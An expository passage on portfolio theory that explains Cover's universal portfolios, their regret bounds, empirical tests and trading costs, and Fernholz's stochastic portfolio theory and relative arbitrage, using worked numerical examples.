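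Suppose two bettors start with equal wealth, and one believes that a coin lands heads 60% of the time while the other believes it is fair. The market's probability of heads is 55%. After one head, the first bettor holds 54.5% of the money and the market's probability rises to 55.5%. If the coin does land heads 60% of the time, a typical run of 300 tosses leaves the first bettor about 420 times as rich as the second, and the market's probability is almost exactly 60%. With more bettors, the money goes to the one whose beliefs are closest to the truth in relative entropy, so the market's final probability is still wrong if all of them are wrong.

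The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied selection in more general markets. In 1992 they showed that if everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth, an investor with correct beliefs who maximises expected log returns will eventually dominate those who keep investing differently. In such a market, Tom's share of total wealth would shrink towards zero even if his beliefs were as accurate as Dick's.

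The result depends on investors saving at the same rate. In the example with the stock, the log-optimal investor's wealth grows at 5.125% a year, while the wealth of the rival with 25% in the stock grows at 3.125%. If the log-optimal investor spends 3% of their wealth each year and the rival spends nothing, the rival will eventually own almost everything. In 2006 Blume and Easley considered investors who choose how much to save as well as what to buy. If these investors can bet on every outcome, are equally patient, and live in an economy whose total output stays within fixed limits, those with correct beliefs survive whatever their attitude to risk, so Harriet would not disappear from such a market.

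Selection is also slow. An investor who is only slightly wrong can keep a large share of the market for centuries, while new investors arrive and old ones die or withdraw their money. And a prediction about who will own the market gives Tom no reason to change his stake, because he already knows that he will probably be poorer than Dick.

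## Universal portfolios: matching the best fixed portfolio without a model

A log-optimal investor has to know the probabilities of future returns, and estimates from past prices are poor even with decades of data. In *Universal Portfolios*, Cover (1991) assumed no probability model and looked for a strategy whose wealth stays close to a benchmark calculated from the actual returns, whatever they turn out to be.

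The benchmark is the constant rebalanced portfolio whose fixed fractions, chosen after seeing all n periods of returns, would have produced the most wealth. Holding a single stock throughout is one such portfolio, so the benchmark ends with at least as much wealth as the best stock. It therefore also at least matches a buy-and-hold index, whose gain is a weighted average of its stocks' gains. Cover wrote that the case for his strategy rests almost entirely on accepting this benchmark as a natural goal.

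### Splitting the money and leaving it alone

An investor who wants to do nearly as well as the best of N advisers, without knowing which one that will be, can give each adviser 1/N of the money and never move any between them. The investor then ends with at least 1/N of what the best adviser would have ended with if given all the money. *The Aggregating Algorithm and Laissez-Faire Investment* (Kalnishkan, 2009) explains Cover's method this way. Successful advisers come to control more of the money, and the advisers' shares change by Bayes' rule, as they do for Kelly bettors in a betting market.

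Cover's advisers are all the constant rebalanced portfolios, of which there are infinitely many. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Spread the starting money evenly over every possible list of fractions.
2. Let each portion compound under its own fixed fractions.
3. Each period, hold the average of all the lists, weighted by the wealth each has built up so far.

The investor does not have to actually divide the money, since the weighted average already gives the total holdings. This strategy is the universal portfolio, and its final wealth is the average final wealth of all constant rebalanced portfolios.

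An investor splits a portfolio between cash and a stock that doubles in the first period and halves in the second, with a share b in the stock.

- At the start, every b from 0 to 1 has the same amount of money, so the investor holds 50% in the stock. The stock doubles and their wealth rises from 1 to 1.5.
- A portfolio with share b now has wealth 1 + b, so those with more stock count for more. The weighted average share is ∫b(1 + b)db / ∫(1 + b)db = 5/9. The stock halves, and the investor's wealth falls to 1.5 × (1 − 5/18) = 13/12, or 1.083.

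The best fixed share in hindsight is a half, which multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125. The universal investor bought more stock just before it fell, but still has 96% as much wealth as the half-stock portfolio. If the stock keeps alternating for 100 periods, the half-stock portfolio multiplies its starting wealth by 361 and the universal portfolio by about 135.

### Why the universal portfolio cannot fall far behind

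The proof in Cover and Ordentlich (1996), in *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, rewrites a product of sums as a sum of products. After n periods, the wealth of a constant rebalanced portfolio b is a product of n sums, one per period. Multiplying it out gives one term for every sequence that names a single asset in each period:

wealth = Σ over sequences (product of the fractions named) × (product of the returns named).

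Holding b therefore divides the starting money among the sequences, as in Stiffelman's derivation. In the two-period example, the division is as follows.

| Sequence | Growth factor | Half-stock portfolio's money | Universal portfolio's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| cash, cash | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| cash, stock | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| stock, cash | 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| stock, stock | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Multiplying each amount by its growth factor and adding the results gives 1.125 and 1.083 again. Each sequence has the same growth factor for both investors, so if the universal investor starts with at least a fraction c of the other's money on every sequence, the universal investor finishes with at least a fraction c of the other's wealth, whatever the returns are.

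To find c for two assets, group the sequences by k, the number of periods in which they name the stock. There are n + 1 groups, and the even spread puts the same amount of money in each, because

∫ (n choose k) bᵏ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ db = 1/(n + 1) for every k.

The best portfolio in hindsight has at most all its money in any one group. Both investors divide a group's money equally among its sequences, so c is at least 1/(n + 1). With m assets, the number of groups is the number of ways to share n periods among m assets, which is at most (n + 1)ᵐ⁻¹. Therefore

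universal wealth / best rebalanced wealth ≥ 1/(n + 1)ᵐ⁻¹.

The universal portfolio's growth rate is at most (m − 1)log₂(n + 1)/n bits below the benchmark's, and this bound shrinks to zero as n grows, for every sequence of returns. Cover's original analysis required returns to stay within fixed limits.

The even spread does worst when one asset beats the others in every period. The best portfolio then has all its money on a single sequence, and the universal portfolio has only 1/(n + 1) of its money there. A half-stock portfolio spreads its money over many groups, so the universal portfolio falls behind it by a factor of only about √n. Cover and Ordentlich's improved version starts with more money near the edges, in proportion to 1/√(b₁b₂…bₘ). This roughly halves the exponent:

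universal wealth / best rebalanced wealth ≥ 1/(2(n + 1)^((m−1)/2)).

For three assets, *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) restates the sharper form of this bound, which is exactly 1/(2n + 1). No strategy can do much better, because in the worst case every strategy trails the benchmark by a factor that also grows like n^((m−1)/2) (Jézéquel, Ostrovskii and Gaillard, *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection*, 2022).

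### The parallel with data compression

As in the betting on English text, the share of the money bet on each sequence of race results can serve as that sequence's probability in a code. The logarithm of the wealth ratio is the number of extra bits the code uses because its designer did not know the symbol frequencies in advance. For a string of 900 ones and 100 zeros, a code designed for those frequencies uses about 469 bits. A code based on the even spread uses at most 10 more, and one based on the improved spread at most 6 more.

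Information theorists already knew these limits for codes, and Cover and Ordentlich proved that they also apply to investment. They also found that races come closest to the limits, so that "uniformly good performance is hardest to achieve for the simplest market." In a race between two horses, the even spread puts (k + 1)/(n + 2) of its wealth on a horse that has won k of n races. This is the learning rule that limits the loss from wrong beliefs to log₂(n + 1) bits.

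Blum and Kalai (1999), in *Universal Portfolios With and Without Transaction Costs*, apply universal portfolios to prediction by combining m language models. They treat each model as a stock whose return is the probability it gave to the next word. For a text of n words, the combined model's log probability is at most (m − 1)log n below that of the best fixed mixture of the models. In statistics, *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) uses the two-asset universal portfolio to bet against a null hypothesis when the best bet is unknown.

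### Tests on pairs of stocks

Cover tested the even spread on pairs of New York Stock Exchange stocks over 22 years. The data set has 5,651 trading days and ends in 1984, according to *Relative utility bounds for empirically optimal portfolios* (2020). Helmbold, Schapire and colleagues repeated the tests in *On-Line Portfolio Selection Using Multiplicative Updates* (1998), which is the source of the table's benchmark for the second pair and of all the figures for IBM and Coca-Cola. The amounts are final wealth from one dollar, and the last column is the benchmark divided by 5,652.

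| Pair | The stocks alone | Best rebalanced portfolio | Universal portfolio | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iroquois Brands, Kin Ark | 8.9 and 4.1 | 73.6 | 38.7 | 0.013 |
| Commercial Metals, Kin Ark | 52.0 and 4.1 | 144.0 | 78.5 | 0.025 |
| Commercial Metals, Mei Corp | 52.0 and 22.9 | 103.0 | 72.6 | 0.018 |
| IBM, Coca-Cola | 13.4 (the better one) | 15.1 | 14.2 | 0.003 |

The universal portfolio beat both stocks in every pair, even when one was as weak as Kin Ark. But Cover chose Iroquois and Kin Ark for their volatility. Rebalancing between IBM and Coca-Cola gained little because they were much less volatile and tended to move together. None of these figures include trading costs.

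The guarantee explains almost none of this success. The natural logarithm of 5,652 is 8.64, so the universal portfolio could have trailed the best fixed mix of Iroquois and Kin Ark by 0.39 a year in log growth over the 22 years. That mix grew by only 0.195 a year, or 21.6% compounded, so the guarantee allowed the universal investor to lose about 18% a year and finish with just over a cent for each dollar invested. The actual shortfall was 0.029 a year. Cover and Ordentlich's improved version guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.23 a year, which still allows an investor to lose about half their money over the same period. With daily trading, the even spread's guaranteed maximum shortfall would take about 1,270 years to fall to 0.01 a year.

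*Can We Learn to Beat the Best Stock* (2011) calls the bound "not very useful" in practice, because the best rebalanced portfolio often does not grow exponentially with the number of trading days.

Cover's calculation used only 21 portfolios, with 0%, 5%, 10% and so on in the first stock, and this cruder method has a better guarantee here. Its final wealth is the average of the 21 portfolios' final values, so it cannot be less than 1/21 of the largest, or $3.50 for Iroquois and Kin Ark. The best portfolio on this coarse grid did almost as well as the best one without it, which Helmbold and colleagues found was worth $73.70. The universal portfolio finished far above the $3.50 minimum because many mixtures did well. An 80/20 split, for example, finished with $37.50.

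Cover also let the investor buy Commercial Metals and Kin Ark with 50% borrowed money, at 6% annual interest. Held alone, these leveraged positions turned a dollar into $19.73 in Commercial Metals and almost nothing in Kin Ark. Adding both as assets still raised the universal portfolio's result from 78.5 to 98.4, against a new benchmark of 262.4.

Helmbold and colleagues' exponentiated gradient algorithm beat the universal portfolio on all four pairs, with 70.9, 110.2, 97.9 and 14.9. It starts with equal fractions. After each period, it multiplies each fraction by exp(ηXᵢ/R), where Xᵢ is the asset's return, R is the portfolio's return and η is a small number such as 0.05, and then rescales the fractions to add up to 1. Its guarantee is weaker than the universal portfolio's. Helmbold and colleagues suggest that algorithms with stronger guarantees may protect against unusual sequences of returns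 that did not occur in these data. The best split for the first pair was 55/45, which also suited an algorithm that starts with equal fractions and changes them slowly.

### Independent and predictable returns

If returns are independent draws from one distribution, the best constant rebalanced portfolio in hindsight approaches the log-optimal one, so the two have the same growth rate. Cover states that the universal portfolio, which the investor can compute without knowing the distribution, then reaches that rate with probability one, provided that the log-optimal portfolio is unique and holds some of every asset.

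When returns are predictable, the benchmark can be far too low. The final wealth of a constant rebalanced portfolio is the product of its growth factors in each period, so it doesn't depend on their order. The universal portfolio's wealth is an average of such products, so it doesn't depend on the order either. Cover pointed out one advantage of this, which is that a crash does no more damage than the same bad days scattered among good ones. But because order doesn't matter, neither the benchmark nor the universal portfolio gains anything from patterns over time.

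In the earlier example of a stock that alternately doubles and halves, an investor who notices the pattern holds the stock before each rise and cash before each fall, and so doubles their money every two periods. After 100 periods they have 2⁵⁰ times their starting wealth, compared with 361 times for the best rebalanced portfolio. The gap is smaller for the stock that repeats its last move 60% of the time, where the log-optimal growth rate is 0.114 bits per period and the best rebalanced portfolio's is 0.085.

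Cover and Ordentlich addressed this by adding a signal with k possible values and running a separate universal portfolio for each value. The new benchmark is the best fixed portfolio for each value, chosen in hindsight. For the alternating stock, a suitable signal is whether the price is above its starting level. Even without knowing what the signal means, the investor is certain to have, after 100 periods, at least 1/204 of the wealth of someone who timed every move perfectly.

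Using more signal values raises both the benchmark and the possible shortfall, which is at most a factor of 2ᵏ(n + 1)^(k(m−1)/2). Helmbold and colleagues used a signal that showed which of two stocks had done better over the past 100 trading days. This signal raised the universal portfolio's result from 40.0 to 86.6 for Iroquois and Kin Ark, and from 14.2 to 21.1 for IBM and Coca-Cola. The benchmarks rose much more, to 307.9 and 118.5. Bhatt, Ryu and Kim extended the guarantee to continuous signals, with a benchmark that also chooses in hindsight how to sort the signals into a few groups.

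*Exact Replication of the Best Rebalancing Rule in Hindsight* (2018) cites work that extends universal portfolios from constant rebalanced portfolios to functionally generated portfolios, whose weights depend on current market weights. *Cover's universal portfolio, stochastic portfolio theory and the numeraire portfolio* (2016) compares the resulting growth rates with that of the log-optimal portfolio.

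### Trading costs

Cover suggested trading only when the expected gain exceeds the cost, but he did not work out a guarantee. Blum and Kalai proved one with a different argument, based on portfolios close to the best one. If a portfolio holds at least a fraction 1 − α of the best portfolio's amount in every asset, it keeps at least (1 − α)ⁿ of the best portfolio's wealth after n periods. With α = 1/(n + 1), that is more than 1/e, or about 37%. A fraction αᵐ⁻¹ of all portfolios are this close, so the universal portfolio invests enough in them to stay near the benchmark.

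Now suppose the investor pays a commission c on purchases. Returning to a nearby portfolio requires trading at most an extra α of wealth each period, which costs at most cα. Blum and Kalai show that the guarantee becomes

universal wealth / best rebalanced wealth ≥ 1/((1 + c)n + 1)ᵐ⁻¹.

For two stocks over 5,651 days, a 4% commission lowers the guaranteed fraction of the benchmark's wealth only from 1/5,652 to 1/5,878. But the benchmark pays commissions too, and they can greatly reduce its wealth. The daily returns of Iroquois and Kin Ark were almost uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 3.4% and 5.0%. If the returns were roughly normal, restoring a 55/45 split meant moving about 1.2% of wealth between the stocks on a typical day. A 1% charge on every purchase and sale would then reduce the final wealth from 73.6 to about 20, and a 2% charge would reduce it to about 5, less than from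 holding Iroquois alone.

Blum and Kalai rebalanced monthly for this reason. With 2% charges on purchases and sales, the universal portfolio no longer made very large gains, although in one of their two sets of stocks it still did much better than the average stock. At high enough commissions, the best rebalanced portfolio is the best single stock.

### Computing the portfolio for many assets

For two stocks over n days, an exact calculation requires storing only n + 1 numbers, one for each group of sequences. For m stocks, storage grows like nᵐ⁻¹, so ten stocks over 5,651 days would need about 10²⁸ numbers. Helmbold and colleagues instead used a grid of portfolios in steps of 10%, which took their computer about nine and a half hours for nine stocks.

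Blum and Kalai proposed approximating the universal portfolio by averaging over randomly chosen portfolios. If the benchmark's wealth is R times the universal portfolio's, (R − 1)/(ε²δ) random portfolios are enough to come within a fraction ε of the universal portfolio's wealth with probability at least 1 − δ. When R is 2, 2,000 portfolios are enough to come within 10% with 95% probability. But R can grow like nᵐ⁻¹, and the number of portfolios can grow at the same rate.

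Kalai and Vempala (2002), in *Efficient Algorithms for Universal Portfolios*, found the first method whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of stocks. It is still impractical, taking around m⁴n¹⁴ steps per period according to Jézéquel and colleagues. Researchers have since looked for faster algorithms with similar guarantees. They measure the shortfall by regret, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the benchmark's wealth to the investor's. The table omits constant factors, and also omits logarithmic factors from running times.

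| Algorithm | Regret after n periods | Time per period |
|---|---|---|
| Universal portfolio | m ln n | m⁴n¹⁴ |
| VB-FTRL | m ln n | m²n |
| AdaMix+DONS | m²(ln n)⁵ | m³ |
| Adaptive LB-FTRL | √(mn ln m) × ln n | m |
| Exponentiated gradient, for limited returns | √(n ln m) | m |

The universal portfolio averages over a distribution of portfolios weighted by past wealth. Jézéquel and colleagues' algorithm, VB-FTRL, approximates this distribution by a bell curve, which makes its centre much easier to compute. For ten assets and 1,000 periods, this reduces the computation per period from about 10⁴⁶ steps to about 10⁵. In *Universal Dynamic Portfolios*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) name VB-FTRL and AdaMix+DONS as the best available compromises between regret and speed. AdaMix+DONS takes hardly any more time as the history gets longer.

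*Data-Dependent Bounds for Online Portfolio Selection Without Lipschitzness and Smoothness* (2023) introduced an even faster algorithm, Adaptive LB-FTRL. Its regret grows roughly as √n in the worst case, but only as m(ln n)² if one asset does best in every period.

These rates describe very long histories. An investor who splits their money equally among the m assets each period earns at least 1/m of the best asset's return, so their regret is at most n ln m. If we ignore constant factors, the bound for AdaMix+DONS on ten assets improves on n ln m only after about 90 million periods. Even the best bounds guarantee little for a large portfolio over a human lifetime. For all 36 stocks in the New York data, Cover and Ordentlich's guarantee allows a regret of 152 over 22 years, while the best rebalanced portfolio turned a dollar into about $251, a log growth of only 5.5.

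### Benchmarks that change over time

Even the best fixed portfolio may do badly in a changing market, but an investor cannot hope to match every changing strategy that could be chosen in hindsight. Blum and Kalai consider a benchmark that chooses when to rebalance as well as which fractions to hold. In each period of their example, one of two stocks, chosen at random, becomes worthless while the other keeps its value. Any investor without foresight keeps half their wealth per period on average. An investor who knows when the losing stock will change can hold both stocks and rebalance only just before each change, keeping about three-quarters on average. After 20 periods, this investor's expected wealth is more than 2,000 times that of an investor without foresight.

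Regret against a changing benchmark depends on how the benchmark changes. Zhang and colleagues add up all the changes in the benchmark's fractions from period to period and call the total P. They prove that worst-case regret must grow like √(mnP) until it reaches the order of n. In their worst case, the benchmark makes small changes, giving tiny fractions to a new set of assets in each stretch of time, and the investor has to discover each set from scratch.

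A benchmark that switches abruptly a few times is easier to follow. If it switches S times, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm has a regret of order m(1 + S)ln(mn), about the same as the regret from starting a new universal portfolio after every switch. The algorithm differs from Cover's only in that each period it spreads a small part of the money evenly across all portfolios, so those that did badly still have some money when conditions begin to favour them.

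## Relative arbitrage: beating the market by a fixed date

Stochastic portfolio theory uses the stock market as a whole as its benchmark, which anyone can buy, unlike the universal portfolio's benchmark, which nobody could have picked in advance. Robert Fernholz, of the investment firm INTECH, set out the theory in a 2002 book, and he and Ioannis Karatzas surveyed it in 2009. The central question is under what conditions an investor can be certain of beating the market by a given date. The portfolios that achieve this depend only on the sizes of companies, so the investor, unlike a log-optimal investor, does not have to estimate expected returns.

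### Wealth relative to the market

A company's market weight μᵢ is its share of the total value of the market. (In the earlier continuous-time formulas, μ stood for excess returns.) An investor who holds every company in proportion to these weights has the market portfolio. It needs no rebalancing, because each holding's share of the portfolio changes in step with the company's market weight.

An investor's relative wealth V is their wealth divided by that of someone who put the same amount into the market portfolio. If weights change only because of returns, and not because companies issue shares or pay dividends, a stock's return divided by the market's return is its new weight divided by its old one. Over one period, a portfolio b therefore multiplies relative wealth by

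Σ bᵢ μᵢ′/μᵢ,

where μ′ lists the new weights. Pal and Wong (2013), in *Energy, entropy, and arbitrage*, base their analysis on this formula, which contains no prices. A crash that halves every share leaves V unchanged.

Suppose a strategy's V starts at 1 and never goes below zero. The strategy is a relative arbitrage from 0 to T if V(T) is at least 1 with probability one and above 1 with positive probability, and a strong relative arbitrage if V(T) is above 1 with probability one. Wong (2015), in *Geometry and Optimization of Relative Arbitrage*, also gives a definition without probabilities, in which V(T) must exceed 1 on every path of market weights that has some stated property.

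A relative arbitrage can still lose money. If the market halves and V is 1.1, the investor loses 45%. Fernholz, Karatzas and Ruf (2016), in *Volatility and Arbitrage*, point out that a sure win against the market and a sure win against cash can be incompatible, because a strategy with limited losses relative to one may have unlimited losses relative to the other.

Many standard models of finance rule out relative arbitrage by assuming that a fair distribution exists, here with returns measured in units of the market, and that the same events are possible under it as under the true distribution. Under the fair distribution, V(T) has an expected value of at most 1. But for a relative arbitrage, V(T) is never below 1 and sometimes above it, so its expected value would have to exceed 1. Stochastic portfolio theory does not assume that such a distribution exists.

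### Returning to fixed fractions

The excess growth rate of a portfolio is its log return minus the weighted average of its assets' log returns. By Jensen's inequality, it is never negative. It is the same whether returns are measured in dollars or in units of the market, since multiplying every return by a common factor adds the same amount to both terms.

For a constant rebalanced portfolio b, the logarithm of relative wealth therefore changes in one period by

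excess growth + Σ bᵢ log(μᵢ′/μᵢ).

The sum is a difference between two relative entropies:

Σ bᵢ log(μᵢ′/μᵢ) = Σ bᵢ log(bᵢ/μᵢ) − Σ bᵢ log(bᵢ/μᵢ′) = D(b‖μ) − D(b‖μ′).

When we add up all the periods, the relative entropies in between cancel, which gives Pal and Wong's identity:

**log V = D(b‖μ at the start) − D(b‖μ now) + accumulated excess growth.**

It holds exactly on every path, without any assumptions about probabilities. Suppose a market consists of two stocks of equal size, and an investor rebalances to hold half in each at the start of every period. The table shows three paths, with logarithms in bits.

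| Weight of the first stock | D(b‖μ) at the end | Accumulated excess growth | log₂V | Relative wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 1.042 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.126 | 0.064 | −0.061 | 0.958 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 | 0 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 1.141 |

In the first period the investor holds the market portfolio, so V stays at 1. They then sell some of the first stock to get back to half in each, so they hold less of it than the market does. If its market weight falls back to 0.5, they finish 4.2% ahead. If it rises to 0.7, they finish 4.2% behind, even though they have accumulated slightly more excess growth. The loss from the market moving away from their portfolio is larger than the gain from excess growth. If the weight later returns to 0.5, they end up 14.1% ahead.

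When the relative price of two stocks moves away from a level and later returns to it, a 50/50 portfolio gains more than any other fixed split, according to *Topics in Stochastic Portfolio Theory* (2015). On the first path, a 60/40 split gains 4.0%, whichever stock has the larger share.

Pal and Wong conclude that a constant rebalanced portfolio will eventually beat the market, and stay ahead, if accumulated excess growth increases without limit and every company's market weight stays above some fixed minimum, which puts a ceiling on D(b‖μ). They acknowledge that the second condition is unrealistic for individual companies, since most already have weights close to zero. An investor who keeps rebalancing to a fixed fraction in a failing company keeps buying its shares as they fall, and can end up behind the market by any amount. The condition is more plausible for industries or countries.

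An investor can reduce this risk by partly following the market. After each period, Pal and Wong's investor moves their portfolio towards the new market weights, just far enough to use up a fraction λ of that period's excess growth. Log relative wealth then depends on the remaining fraction, 1 − λ, of accumulated excess growth, and on the relative entropy between the portfolio and the market, which now stay closer together. With λ at 0.3, this strategy beat a two-stock market of Apple and Starbucks from 1994 to 2012, and a market of 18 emerging countries from 2001 to 2013. Neither test included trading costs, and two tests are too few to show how often the strategy would work.

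### Excess growth as a relative entropy

Excess growth is itself a relative entropy. As before, let sᵢ = bᵢXᵢ/R be asset i's share of the portfolio at the end of the period. Then log(bᵢ/sᵢ) = log R − log Xᵢ, and averaging this with weights bᵢ gives

excess growth = log R − Σ bᵢ log Xᵢ = D(b‖s).

D(b‖s) therefore measures how far the portfolio has drifted from its intended fractions. If a portfolio starts with half in cash and half in a stock that doubles, the final shares are one-third and two-thirds, and D(b‖s) is 0.085 bits. It is also 0.085 bits if the stock halves. This is the portfolio's entire growth rate, because cash and the stock both have an average log return of zero.

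Campbell and Wong considered measures of relative volatility that are functions of a portfolio's fractions and its assets' returns. They proved that excess growth is essentially the only one that satisfies the following conditions, along with a technical one that excludes pathological functions.

- Relabelling the assets makes no difference, and neither do assets that the portfolio does not hold.
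- The function is zero if all the assets held have the same return.
- Multiplying all the returns by the same factor makes no difference.
- For a portfolio made up of smaller portfolios, the function equals its value when each smaller portfolio counts as a single asset, plus the weighted average of its values inside the smaller portfolios.

Every such function is a constant multiple of the excess growth rate. The proof turns the conditions into a known list of properties that only relative entropy satisfies. The variance of log returns, which is about twice the excess growth when returns are small, meets every condition except the last. The last condition lets an investor in several countries, for example, split excess growth exactly into the part from rebalancing between countries and the part from rebalancing within them.

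Excess growth is not a sensible goal by itself. Campbell and Wong show that if the returns are known and all different, the portfolio with the most excess growth holds only the best and the worst asset. If one stock is about to double and another to halve, that portfolio has 39% in the first and 61% in the second, and gains 8%, while the first stock alone gains 100%. When returns are uncertain, the portfolio with the highest expected excess growth is also log-optimal if all the assets have the same expected log return, as do cash and a stock that is equally likely to double or halve.

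### Portfolios generated by a function

Fernholz generalised the constant rebalanced portfolio by letting the fractions depend on the current market weights. The investor chooses a positive function G of the market weights and holds

bᵢ = μᵢ × (1 + ∂ᵢlog G − Σ μⱼ ∂ⱼlog G),

where ∂ᵢ is the derivative with respect to the i-th weight. This is a functionally generated portfolio. Substituting these fractions into the formula for relative wealth shows that, in one period, V changes by the factor

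[G(μ) + Σ ∂ᵢG × (μᵢ′ − μᵢ)] / G(μ).

The numerator is the height, at the new weights, of the plane that touches the graph of G at the old weights. If G is concave, its graph lies below this plane, so V grows by at least G(μ′)/G(μ). The excess over this ratio is a profit from volatility, and it is larger when G curves more sharply or the weights move further. Adding up all the periods gives Fernholz's master formula:

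log V = log[G(μ now)/G(μ at the start)] + accumulated profit from volatility.

Fernholz derived it in continuous time, where the profit per unit of time depends on the second derivatives of G and the covariances of the market weights. The formula does not contain expected returns, and the investor can compute both terms from observed weights.

| Portfolio | Fraction in company i | Generating function G |
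|---|---|---|
| Market | μᵢ | a constant |
| Constant rebalanced | bᵢ | product of μᵢ to the power bᵢ |
| Diversity-weighted (0 < p < 1) | proportional to μᵢᵖ | (Σ μᵢᵖ)^(1/p) |
| Entropy-weighted | proportional to −μᵢ ln μᵢ | −Σ μᵢ ln μᵢ |

For a constant rebalanced portfolio, log G equals −D(b‖μ) plus a constant, so the master formula becomes Pal and Wong's identity. The diversity-weighted portfolio ranges from the equal-weighted portfolio at p = 0 to the market portfolio at p = 1.

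Investors can also fit G to data. Monoyios and Pricilia (2025), in *Neural Functionally Generated Portfolios*, trained a neural network to choose the concave G that would have maximised V over the previous 200 trading days, used that G for the next 20 days, and then retrained the network. On five years of prices for a few large technology companies, the resulting portfolio beat the equal-weighted, diversity-weighted and market portfolios in nearly every test period. But this is weak evidence about the market as a whole, because the test used so few companies, all chosen after they had become large.

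### A date by which the lead is certain

The entropy of the market weights, H(μ), cannot fall below zero, so we can calculate a date by which the investor is certain to be ahead. The argument is simplest in Karatzas and Johannes Ruf's version of Fernholz's method, in which relative wealth is a sum instead of a product.

Let the value of the whole market be 1, so that company i is worth μᵢ. The investor holds ln(1/μᵢ) + A units of each company, where a unit is the entire company and A starts at zero. These holdings are worth Σ μᵢ ln(1/μᵢ) + A = H(μ) + A. When the weights change to μ′, the A units of every company are still worth A in total. The rest is now worth

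Σ μᵢ′ ln(1/μᵢ) = H(μ′) + D(μ′‖μ).

The investor adds D(μ′‖μ) to A and rebalances to ln(1/μᵢ′) + A units of each company. This costs H(μ′) plus the new A, which is exactly what they have. A is therefore the accumulated variation of the market weights, measured by the relative entropy from each period's new weights to its old ones. Dividing by the starting value gives the investor's relative wealth:

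V = [H(μ now) + A] / H(μ at the start).

Once A exceeds the initial entropy, V is above 1 even if one company takes over the whole market and H(μ) drops to zero, so the investor is certain to be ahead from then on.

In a market of two equal stocks, the initial entropy is 1 bit. Each time one stock's weight goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and back, A rises by 0.0585 bits, so the portfolio is certain to be ahead of the market after 18 round trips.

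In continuous time, A grows at half the weighted average variance of the companies' log weights. If it grows by at least 0.04 a year, which corresponds to a typical volatility of 28% relative to the market, then for 500 companies of equal size the wait is

ln 500 / 0.04 = 6.21 / 0.04 = 155 years.

The 4% is an assumption, not an estimate. The guaranteed lead is also small at first. After 200 years it is only 29%, or about 0.13% a year.

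The typical result depends on how the market's entropy, H(μ), changes. If H(μ) is the same after ten years as at the start, the investor is 6.4% ahead of the market. If instead the market has become concentrated by then, with ten equal-sized companies making up half of it and 490 equal-sized companies making up the rest, H(μ) falls to 4.94 and the investor is 14% behind.

A limit on concentration makes the wait shorter, because the investor only has to make up for the largest possible fall in entropy.

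| Entropy at the start | Lowest possible entropy | Years until the lead is certain, at 0.04 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6.21 (500 equal companies) | 0 | 155 |
| 4.94 (ten companies make up half the market) | 0 | 124 |
| 6.21 | 4.94 | 32 |

### Whether real markets meet the conditions

Fernholz's 2002 results allow relative arbitrage over long periods under two conditions. The first is diversity, which means that no company's weight ever exceeds some fixed level below 100%. The second is that every combination of stocks, including those that mix long and short positions, keeps at least a minimum amount of risk. *Relative Arbitrage* (2020) credits Fernholz and co-authors with extending this in 2005 to periods of any length.

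Fernholz and colleagues consider diversity a mild condition, which any market with some antitrust regulation would satisfy. They think the condition on risk is much stronger and probably impossible to check statistically, because it must hold at every moment for even the least risky combination of hundreds of stocks. Fernholz and Karatzas therefore replaced it in 2005 with the condition that A grows at some minimum rate or faster. This condition is enough for relative arbitrage over a long period, without a separate assumption about diversity, and A can be calculated from observed prices.

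Fernholz and colleagues plot A for the US market from 1926 to 2005. Campbell and Wong calculated a related quantity, the excess growth of an equal-weighted portfolio of the 500 largest US stocks, over every 20-day period from 1962 to 2024. The accumulated total rises steadily, with sharp increases in the 2008 financial crisis and early 2020. This is good evidence that US stocks have kept moving relative to one another. However, the theorem requires a minimum rate that is certain to hold in the future, which past data cannot establish, so an investor's lead over the market is certain only in a model that includes this minimum.

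Diversity matters in practice long before one company dominates the market. Campbell and Wong report that, as of 2026, the diversity of the US market is low by historical standards because large technology companies have grown. An investor with an entropy-weighted or equal-weighted portfolio will have underperformed the market as diversity fell. Campbell and Wong also cite research showing that the results of professional managers of large-company funds, relative to the market, tend to move with changes in diversity.

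### Shorter periods

For more than ten years, researchers did not know whether a minimum rate of variation also made relative arbitrage possible over short periods. Fernholz and colleagues proved that in general it does not. They constructed markets that always vary at least at this minimum rate but have fair prices, so no strategy can be a relative arbitrage.

Such markets can exist only for a limited time. In a fair market, the expected value of V is at most 1, so the expected growth in A is at most the expected fall in entropy. Since entropy cannot fall below zero, a fair market that starts with 500 equal companies cannot keep up a rate of 0.04 a year for more than 155 years.

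With three companies, the market weights can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents one company making up the whole market. Suppose the point always moves at right angles to the line from it to the centre, and is equally likely to go either way. Each step is fair because each company's expected weight equals its current weight. But by Pythagoras' theorem, each step takes the point slightly further from the centre. The market stays volatile while becoming steadily more concentrated, and rebalancing brings no sure profit until the point reaches an edge.

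With only two companies, the point can move only along a line. If it is volatile and fair, it may reach one end within any period, and then variation stops. A fair market with two companies therefore cannot guarantee a minimum rate of variation. Fernholz and colleagues show that when a two-company market does have this guarantee, relative arbitrage exists over every period.

Relative arbitrage also exists over every period in some larger markets. *An example of short-term relative arbitrage* (2015) describes a strategy for markets in which the lowest possible entropy stays constant. The investor holds the market portfolio until entropy nears this minimum, then switches to a portfolio generated by entropy. Since entropy can hardly fall further, even a short period of volatility is enough to put the investor ahead of the market. If entropy never gets that low, the investor matches the market,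 so this is a relative arbitrage but not necessarily a strong one. The strategy fails in the triangle example because the minimum keeps falling. According to *Relative Arbitrage*, such arbitrage also exists if no company fails and the smallest company is volatile enough.

### Price impact

These results assume that trading is free. As with the log-optimal portfolio, a proportional trading cost would bankrupt anyone who rebalanced continuously, so the master formula cannot be corrected just by adding a cost term.

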